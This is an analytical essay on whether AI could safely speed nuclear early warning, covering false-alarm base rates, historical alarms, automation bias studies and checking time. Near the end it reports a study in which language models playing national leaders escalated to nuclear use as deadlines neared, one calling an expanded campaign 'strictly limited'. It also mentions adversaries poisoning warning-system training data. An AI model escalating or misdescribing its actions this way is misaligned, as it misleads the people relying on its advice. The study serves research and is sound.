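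No one in this dispute offers a measurement of either the time AI saves or the time spent checking its output. The critics have shown that checking an opaque model's output probably takes some time, but not that it takes more time than AI saves. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) repeats their point that verification could offset any time gained. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, gathered 20 specialists for a day in July 2026 and reported a range of views. The report adds little independent support because the argument was already circulating among the same people. The chapter by Amoroso and colleagues appears in *Nuclear Weapon Risks in a Problematic Time*, a collection of talks from a 2024 conference that Pugwash helped to organise.

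Even if AI saves time overall, the leader might not get that time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, relying on press investigations with anonymous sources. One source said output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The software saved a great deal of time, which commanders used to demand more targets. The comparison is loose because nuclear warning officers have no such quota and the missile's flight time sets their deadline. But commanders who get a first report within seconds might start to expect an answer just as quickly.

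A policy statement that Congress passed for the 2025 fiscal year, quoted by Hays, says AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions weapons systems, the validation of orders and the need for human action to carry them out, but not the time for checking a warning. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls time "the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis" and warns that as it shrinks, so do the chances to verify, consult and exercise political judgement. Unless a rule reserves the minutes AI saves for those purposes, a military could use them to respond sooner instead.

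### What an alarm is worth

How much checking an alarm needs depends on how likely it is to be true, and even a very good sensor can produce alarms that are probably false. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 1% chance of attack.

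The chance that an alarm means a real attack is low because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. It is easily confused with the 99% detection rate, which is the chance that an attack triggers an alarm.

Confidence scores, like the ones the Defense Innovation Unit wants attached to alerts, can make the confusion worse. Developers often train a classifier on a data set in which the rare event is much more common than in real life, because otherwise the model would have almost nothing to learn from. If half the examples were attacks, the alarm described above would be correct 99.99% of the time in that data set, and the software could display that figure. In service, the same alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack, but the software could still display 99.99% unless the developers had corrected the score for how rare attacks are. An officer with three minutes to report needs to know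 which number is on the screen.

Better filtering would make an alarm more likely to signal a real attack, though perhaps by less than expected. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer without missing any more attacks, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 9%. False alarms would have to become a hundred times rarer for that chance to reach 50%.

A second sensor can do much better. If it were wrong 1 time in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm nearly all of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. An alarm from both sensors would then mean about a 91% chance of attack. If the second sensor detected nothing after the first raised an alarm, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

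All of this depends on the two sensors failing independently. The table shows what happens if the second sensor sometimes repeats the first one's false alarm and otherwise errs 1 time in 1,000, as before.

| How often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | False alarms it confirms, out of 10,000 | Chance of attack when both report one |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 110 | 47% |
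| 1 time in 10 | 1,009 | 9% |
| 1 time in 2 | 5,005 | 2% |

A second sensor that repeats the first one's error half the time provides almost no confirmation, because its agreement raises the estimated probability of an attack only from 1% to 2%. If the sensors' errors were independent, agreement would raise the estimate to 91%, but if the second sensor repeats even one in a hundred of the first one's errors, the estimate falls to 47%. Engineers would find such a weak link between the sensors' errors hard to detect in advance, because it would show up only in false alarms, which are rare.

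The starting odds would also change in a crisis. If intelligence led a leader to put the daily chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the first sensor would raise it to about 91%. But almost all of the difference between 1% and 91% would come from the leader's beliefs about the adversary, which could be wrong. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, for example if commanders accept more of them in exchange for speed. If they became ten times as common, the same alarm would raise the chance of attack to only about 50%.

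In the net-gain formula, then, some minutes of checking are worth more than others. Four minutes of rerunning the same satellite data through the model might raise the confidence shown on the display but barely change the odds that the warning is correct. A shorter check against a separate source could make the warning credible or almost rule it out.

### Errors that sensors and models share

An AI that fuses every sensor feed does not necessarily provide a source of evidence separate from those feeds. Lin illustrates this with an American false alarm of November 1979, in which a training tape ended up in a live warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin concludes that an AI combining the sensor data to decide whether an attack was underway would almost certainly have reported one. To recognise the error, someone had to look outside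 the data such an AI would have received.

The tape made the display show the same false alarm from every sensor. A better model would not have solved the problem, because the fault was in the input. Lin makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some way to test it against the truth.

Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would assess the data and vote on the result. This sensibly protects against errors peculiar to one model, such as a hallucination or a bias from its training. It would not have helped with the tape, since each model would have received the same false data. Models can also share errors if their developers trained them on the same synthetic attacks, so agreement among three models may be much weaker evidence than three independent assessments.

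The value of the rule depends on how different the models are and on what data each one receives. One arrangement would give satellite data to one model and radar data to another, and show the officer both results before any fusion. This would keep more of the protection that two kinds of sensor provide, but the officer would need time to compare the results. A single fused score would be quicker to read but would hide any disagreement between the sensors.

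Deliberate deception makes independence harder to achieve. The calculation above assumes errors are accidental, but an adversary trying to mislead a warning system would have a reason to make several sources wrong in the same way. In the CSIS debate, Scharre warned that adversaries could feed AI systems misleading signals or corrupt their training data in ways that are hard to notice. Shaw and colleagues cite the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to make planting false data easier than detecting it. It is very uncertain how likely anyone would be to try this against a nuclear warning system, since it might provoke a nuclear attack on the deceiver. The possibility is still a reason to have at least one check that does not pass through the same software.

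The Pugwash workshop's report similarly says that decision-makers need "access to independent assessments", along with the authority and time to reject an AI's recommendation. In the American system, the best independent check on a satellite warning is a radar track, and processing the satellite data faster cannot make the radar detect the missile sooner. A president who got the first call two minutes sooner would have more time to question advisers, but no more time between radar confirmation and the launch deadline. Software could lengthen that interval only by saving time after the radar detects the missile, for example by matching the radar and satellite tracks faster or by shortening the ten minutes that Blair allows for sending the order and launching.

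## How long false alarms take to clear

On Blair's schedule, a president who wants to launch before impact has about seven minutes to decide after the briefing. That may be enough if people can usually identify a false alarm in two or three minutes, but not if they often need twenty. The evidence on how long they need comes from a few real alarms, the best documented of which are more than 30 years old, and from models that extrapolate from those alarms.

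### How many alarms there are

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two U.S. senators, is the fullest public account of how American officers handled false alarms. The report describes two levels of conference call below the missile attack conference, which includes the president. Duty officers at the command posts hold a missile display conference to work out what a sensor has detected. If the NORAD commander thinks there may be a threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join a threat assessment conference. By October 1980 nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

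Most display conferences were routine, but 78 in 1979 dealt with a possible threat to North America. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. Display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year and totaled 999, or about 143 a year. NORAD held only six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Marsh attributes the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not show that the system was getting worse.

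Hart and Goldwater list the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, only two of which resulted from false data. The other two involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles as a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual.

### The training data of November 1979

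On 9 November 1979, the training data in Lin's example made NORAD's computers show a large Soviet missile attack. A technician had loaded the training tape by mistake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead identifies routine testing of an overworked computer system as the apparent cause.

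Officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that, six minutes after the alarm, the satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Missile crews had gone on the highest alert, bomber crews had boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

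The alarm reached a threat assessment conference, but accounts differ on which senior officials heard about it at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that top leaders convened to assess the threat. But defense officials told reporters that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top government or military officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

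### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 have the best public timings, which come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a declassified memo to President Carter. In the early hours of 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles heading for the United States. The count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the count was 2,020. Six minutes after that, a display at the Pentagon also began to show missiles, and it soon showed 220 as having already landed.

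A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to test the lines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could easily check the sensors because the raw readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output.

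How long the alarm took to clear depends on whether that means recognising the error or ending the response to it. In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, the defense secretary reported that the right people in the command centres recognised the error within two to three minutes (Brown, 1980). But the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended a minute later. In the meantime, new false missiles kept appearing while officers looked for the source.

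The alarm rose to the second level even though the command posts believed it was false. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference set off more precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that began during this confusion.

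Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred. A software change meant to catch the error did not work immediately, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD at once expressed no confidence in the displays, and officials did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The bomber alert still lasted 17 minutes, even though staff already knew about the fault and were investigating it.

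Accounts differ on which of these alarms led to a famous phone call in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly told in the middle of the night that Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979 and writes that the warning turned out to be false just before Brzezinski was to telephone the president. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980 and puts the number of missiles at 2,200. A number made up of twos and zeros fits the faulty chip better than the training data, though the memo to Carter does not list 2,200 among the false displays.

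### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer processing satellite data signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. The London think tank Chatham House puts the total at five and says the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

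*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account of Petrov's false alarm. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also view the satellite picture, which did not confirm the launches, though Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more missiles, and that the new satellite system was unreliable. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50. He relied heavily on what he expected an American attack to look like, but a small strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much like this alarm.

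Chatham House estimates that there were 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov had no set minimum or maximum time to decide. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes an interview in which he recalled, "There was no rule about how long we were allowed to think." He knew he was right to judge the alarm false only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived. Any false alarm about missiles in flight will clear when none arrive, but that is too late for a leader who wants to launch before impact.

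How high the alarm went is uncertain, but Podvig thinks the computer's first warning probably went automatically to the General Staff, as earlier ones had. Nothing suggests officers there were preparing to act on it, and Podvig expects they would have recognised it as false even without Petrov. At most, they would have asked the leadership to send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not order a launch. They would then typically have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

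An earlier Soviet alarm took longer to clear relative to the missile's flight time. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling superiors. Warning of the simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. Blair's schedule allows ten minutes for the order and launch, so a leader who wanted to launch the whole land-based force would have had to decide about three minutes before officers called off the alarm.

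### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar near the Norwegian border detected a rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had sent a notice of the launch, but it probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from that site.

Podvig concludes only that the warning probably reached some command centre in Moscow, and he doubts the popular account that it reached the president. Boris Yeltsin announced the day after the alarm that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which he could authorise a launch, to talk to military leaders. The Hudson Institute repeats a version in which a commander-in-chief, presumably Yeltsin, opened the briefcase in preparation for a possible retaliatory launch. However, no knowledgeable source without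 a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the alarm, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day.

His account does not establish how many minutes the alarm lasted or what evidence ended it, so the most famous case of a leader facing a false alarm is almost useless for measuring how long such alarms take to clear.

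| Alarm | Time until people judged it false | Time until it was over | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 6 minutes | Unclear | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 to 3 minutes | 33 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| 6 June 1980 | Within minutes | 17 minutes | Missile display conference |
| 26 September 1983 | Unclear | 23 minutes | Probably the General Staff |
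| 25 January 1995 | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed |

### Alarms that outlast the deadline

An alarm is most dangerous if it is still open when a leader has to decide. The simplest way to model this is to assume that clearing times follow an exponential distribution. If *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time an alarm takes to clear, then:

Share of alarms still open = e^(−w/y)

Multiplying that share by the number of alarms a year gives the number that outlast the deadline each year. The table uses an assumed average clearing time of four minutes and the American alarm rates for 1977 to 1983.

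| Time since the alarm began | Share still open | Alarms still open, if all 143 possible threats a year count | Alarms still open, if only threat assessment conferences count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 22% | 32 a year | One every 5 years |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 12 a year | One every 14 years |
| 20 minutes | 0.7% | 1 a year | One every 170 years |

The result depends heavily on the alarm rate chosen. Counting every possible threat probably exaggerates the danger, because it implies that about 80 alarms in those seven years stayed open for more than ten minutes, yet only six reached a threat assessment conference. Officers may have kept some long alarms at the lower level, but ordinary alarms probably took less than four minutes to clear on average.

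Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's alarm data. They concluded that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would carry about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The risk can be that high even when checking is fairly quick. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring 21 possible threats. If each had a 3% chance of outlasting the deadline, there would be a nearly 50% chance that at least one did. With an average clearing time of four minutes, 3% of alarms would still be open after 14 minutes.

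Marsh had criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that an alarm unresolved at the deadline would automatically lead to retaliation. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because a president can decide not to launch.

Marsh's own model is much more reassuring if the president waits for two kinds of sensor to report an attack. It assumes one serious false alarm a year and that the sensors' errors are independent. For a mistaken launch, a second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped for at least three minutes of a half-hour flight. Marsh calculated that this would happen about once in 19,000 years. If one sensor were enough, a mistaken launch could happen in as little as a year.

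The 19,000-year figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Marsh writes that in the six serious alarms the sensor sites had no sign of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater's list includes one alarm in which a radar detected a real object and another involving four real Soviet missiles. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 fit Marsh's description, but they arose in computers that handled data after it left the sensors, where a single fault can create false data that appears to come from several sensors at once.

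*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues used the exponential formula for alarms during a crisis, and assumed that a single unresolved display-level alarm could then count as evidence of attack. Their *Appendix and Supplement* to that paper (2013) lists the inputs, including an average clearing time of one to six minutes, most likely three and a half, based on work by Wallace and colleagues and by Sennott. For an American president prepared to act on one kind of sensor, the most likely decision time is about 20 minutes if the missiles come from Russian territory and just over three minutes if they come from a submarine.

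If alarms take three and a half minutes to clear on average, about 40% are still open after a decision time of three and a quarter minutes, but only 0.3% are still open after 20 minutes. This helps to explain why Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for the annual risk of 0.02% to 7%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They used the American alarm counts from 1977 to 1983, assumed that Russia's system worked much the same way, and acknowledged that nobody had tested the exponential form against data. NORAD has not released alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so they could not check whether the old counts still applied.

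They had even less evidence about what leaders would do. For a crisis, they treated every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For calmer times, they counted 1995 as the one case in which a leader considered launching and declined, which lowers the average probability from a half to a third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin probably faced no such decision, the model loses its only evidence of restraint and the average goes back up to a half, so a less alarming account of 1995 produces a higher estimate of risk.

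### Why a few old cases cannot settle the tail

A minimum time for checking has to cover slow alarms as well as average ones, and the evidence on slow alarms is the weakest. Even if all six of the serious American alarms had cleared within 20 minutes, the true share of such alarms that last longer could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the share was below 0.7%, as in the example, NORAD would need about 440 serious alarms in a row to clear within 20 minutes, which would take about 500 years at the old rate.

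The exponential formula fills this gap with the assumption that an alarm that has gone unexplained for ten minutes is as likely to clear in the next minute as one that has just begun. In practice, the easy alarms probably clear first, so those that remain are harder than average.

Suppose instead that 80% of alarms are easy and take two minutes on average, while 20% are hard and take 12. The overall average is still four minutes, so a planner who knew only the average could not tell this case from the previous one. The share still open after ten minutes is also about the same, at 9%. But after 20 minutes 4% are still open, more than five times the share the exponential formula gives.

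The historical cases also leave it unclear which time to use. The alarm of 3 June 1980 could be counted as taking 3 minutes or 33 to clear, and with so few cases that choice could largely determine the average. The shorter figure better measures how quickly duty officers recognised the error, but the longer one may be closer to what a leader would face if the display kept showing new missiles and nobody could explain them.

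If NORAD's records include how long each of the 999 possible threats took to clear, analysts could measure the slowest clearance times directly instead of assuming a formula. Nearly all of those alarms came in peacetime, though, and low tension helped officers doubt the apparent attack in 1979. During a crisis, people might take longer to accept the same evidence that an alarm is false.

### How AI could change the number of alarms and the time each takes

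In the exponential model, clearing alarms faster helps more than having fewer of them. Halving the number of alarms halves the number still open after ten minutes. Halving the average clearing time, from four minutes to two, cuts the number still open to about a twelfth of what it was. Fault-detecting software could therefore be very valuable.

The value of filtering out false alarms depends on which ones the software removes. It would probably remove the easy ones first. In the example with easy and hard alarms, removing all the easy ones would cut the total from 143 a year to about 29. But about five a year would still be open after 20 minutes, the same as before, because nearly all the slow alarms were hard ones. The average clearing time would rise from 4 minutes to 12 without anyone working more slowly. A tool that halved the time needed for the hard alarms would cut the number still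 open after 20 minutes from about five a year to about one.

AI could also create alarms that take longer to recognise as false. The missile counts produced by the faulty chip in 1980 were obviously wrong because they jumped around and differed between command posts. A model trained on realistic simulations of an attack might make more plausible mistakes, and these could look the same at every command post.

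Filtering would also change the people who do the checking. Analysts who see many false alarms develop a bias towards "no threat", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance*, which reports laboratory experiments on detecting targets. That bias could make them miss a real attack, but a similar scepticism helped Petrov reach the right answer. Officers who rarely saw a false alarm might take the next one more seriously and need longer to reject it. They would also have less practice. American duty officers held more than 2,200 display conferences in the first half of 1980, but with a very good filter, an officer's first real alarm might be a hard one.

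## How long people need to question a machine's assessment

When a faulty chip made American warning displays show false missiles in June 1980, officers could check the raw sensor readings and recognised the error within minutes. An officer checking a machine-learning model might see only a label, a score and a short summary.

It is hard to know how long that officer would need, because none of the evidence below measures how long people take to check an AI's warning of a nuclear attack. The evidence comes from flight simulators, online experiments, a virtual-reality exercise and a few military cases. It is more useful for working out which parts of the job take time and whether extra minutes would help.

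### Five parts of the job

Suppose a model reports two missiles heading for North America, with a score of 99%. To question that report, someone has to notice that something may be wrong, understand the report, think of a way it could be mistaken, get other evidence and decide.

People checking a machine's assessment also need to notice what is missing, such as a report that a second sensor should have sent by now. Practice makes people quicker at spotting patterns they have seen before, but it probably helps less with a fault that has never been included in a drill.

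To understand a machine's assessment, such as a 99% score, people need to know what the score refers to and which sensors it came from. Officers can learn most of this in peacetime, because the meaning of a score does not change from one alert to the next. A president who rarely sees the display would need someone to explain it during the alert.

To question a machine's assessment, people need a specific idea of how it could be wrong. Petrov had one in 1983, when he distrusted the new satellite system. Training can give people a list of known faults to check, but a new model may fail in ways not on the list.

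Getting other evidence is probably the slowest part of questioning an assessment, and training shortens only the beginning of it. A trained officer knows whom to call and what to ask, but still has to wait for an answer, or for the missile to rise above a radar's horizon.

Rehearsal also speeds up the mechanics of deciding, such as choosing from a list of options and reading out a code. There is no obvious reason it should speed up weighing whether to kill millions of people. A leader who became much faster at that might have stopped weighing the decision.

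### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both kinds of error by giving 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the rest had only their instruments.

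When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had the aid responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it and would have taken seconds to read.

Professional airline pilots made the same kinds of error in an earlier simulator study by members of this team. Expertise evidently does not remove the bias, though pilots know their instruments far better than a president knows a warning display.

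*Automation Bias and Errors*, a follow-up by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, tested two possible remedies for automation bias. Training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at catching problems the aid had missed. Working in pairs made no difference to either error. The finding about pairs is a reason for caution about the Nobel laureates' proposal to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second person may add little if they look at the same screen, but could add a lot if they have a separate source of evidence.

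A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only weak evidence about officers, but a short familiarisation course might give officers just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

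Amoroso and colleagues explain the bias partly through Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, analytical thinking, which he acknowledged was a simplification. People tend to keep the fast answer when they have little time to examine it. They also tend to treat information they cannot see as if it did not exist, and to keep later judgements close to the first number or verdict they were given. On this account, an officer who sees "attack, 99%" may start from that figure and never think to ask about the radar.

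People also defer to the machine because they fear blame. An officer who wrongly overrides the system will be held personally responsible, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. More time would not change that incentive. But people can resist it, as the American officers of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov in 1983 did when they rejected their computers' warnings.

### Whether a few more seconds help

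*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of extra time. Participants predicted students' performance with help from an AI, and the time they had for each case varied. When the AI was wrong, people moved further from its answer if they had more time. This supports the basic idea of a minimum decision time, although the extra time was only seconds and nobody's life depended on the answer.

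In a second experiment, people got more time and an explanation when the AI's confidence was low. This improved results when those low-confidence assessments were wrong. A warning centre that copied the method would save time on routine cases, but officers would have the least time to question wrong assessments made with very high confidence.

The point at which people see an AI's answer may matter as much as how long they have to question it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply got the advice with an explanation, but they liked the system less.

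In a warning centre, the equivalent would be for an officer to record a judgement from the raw satellite and radar data before seeing the model's assessment. This would use some of the time the model was supposed to save, and so increase the extra checking time in the net-gain formula. The method seems better suited to one or two suspected missiles than to a large attack, which would produce too much raw data for a person to look through.

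### The Patriot crew's minute

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a power failure on board.

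The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not check their display against the wider picture at headquarters.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In this case, a short delay would probably have saved two lives, even if the crew had done nothing during it.

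Extra time can therefore help by letting people think harder about the evidence they have and by letting more evidence come in. The second benefit is more dependable because it helps even people who trust the machine. But waiting is also risky. If the object really had been a missile aimed at the Patriot crew's radar, waiting for a better track could have killed them.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

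Journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on unnamed sources, reported 20-second reviews of AI-generated targets in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes their account and has described its systems as tools for analysts, who must check each target independently.

Amoroso and colleagues cite sources who said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked individuals as suspected militants. They reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target, to make sure that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to a militant group.

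If this is accurate, the check could catch only targets who were not men. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it, even if the officer took two minutes to confirm that he was a man. To catch that error, someone would have had to ask why the system had marked him and look at the underlying intelligence. One source complained that there was "no time to delve deep into the target".

Superiors also reportedly judged officers by how many targets they produced, so an officer given more time might not use it to ask harder questions.

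### A president in a headset

*The Nuclear Biscuit* is a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg. The participant plays a newly sworn-in American president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way. Advisers describe the attack and the options, and a military aide stands by with the launch codes.

Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The New York Times reported a decision time of 15 minutes for an earlier demonstration, somewhat longer than a president would have on Blair's schedule.

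Most participants launched. While the study was still running, Kütt told a journalist that the great majority had picked one of the three options offered and that "only very few decided not to respond", according to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a press account. Riles later wrote in a newsletter that two-thirds launched, even when they heard that the alarm might be false. That is a smaller share than "great majority" suggests, perhaps because Kütt's earlier description covered different participants or because responses were counted differently.

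On either account, being told that the warning might be false did not stop most people. In interviews, participants said they wished they had known more but felt pressed to decide. Princeton SGS describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results "call into question" whether a president would decide rationally during an incoming strike.

The study is weaker evidence about time than it first appears, because the public descriptions mention only one time limit and so do not show whether the same people would have decided against launching if they had 30 minutes. The list of options may also have made them more likely to launch. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose "no launch" when it is an explicit option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. If so, adding "no launch" to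 the options on the briefing sheet might prevent more mistaken launches than giving people several more minutes to decide, and it would take none of the missile's flight time.

Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts from *Nuclear Biscuit* of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, for release in December 2025. Researchers could use them to see how many participants questioned the warning before choosing an option, and what answers they got.

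### Advice that changes near a deadline

A leader might also get advice from a language model, or from staff who used one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how such models behave when they play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced, played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

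In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for a full strategic exchange, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

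Nine games had no explicit deadline, and 12 ended at a fixed turn. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, where its median highest action was 175, compared with 900 in the games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median highest action was around 850 in both conditions, so a deadline does not affect every model in the same way.

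The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking, so the games do not show what happens when a model has to answer faster. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. The samples are also small, as the percentages for GPT-5.2 imply only six appearances without a deadline and eight with one.

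A deadline changed the stakes in these games, because a model that was losing when the turns ran out had lost for good. A president considering launch under attack faces similar pressure, because land-based missiles still in their silos may not survive. A few more minutes to think would not remove that pressure, since it comes from the deadline itself.

These results suggest a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline could recommend far more aggressive action as a deadline approaches, when people have the least time to examine its reasons. Asking the model about its own bias might not help. Midway through one game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that time pressure could push its assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited". The game's random accident rule then escalated the campaign to all-out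 nuclear war.

### More information than anyone can read

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis even if people keep formal control. Warnings, images, reports and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can take them in. Some will be false, but Slovic and Lin also worry about accurate ones. In their example, AI correctly detects that an adversary's mobile missile launchers are moving, and an anxious official reads the movement as possible preparation.

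Extra time helps less when reports arrive faster than people can read them. Suppose a hypothetical team receives ten reports a minute and can read four. It would have 30 unread reports after five minutes and 60 after ten. More time would leave it further behind unless someone reduced the flow or picked out the few reports that bear on whether the warning is true. An AI could pick them out, but the team would then have to trust its selection.

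*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which offers evidence that accurate facts are not enough. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike that would end it sooner and save American troops. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6% in a separate group told that it would kill 2 million.

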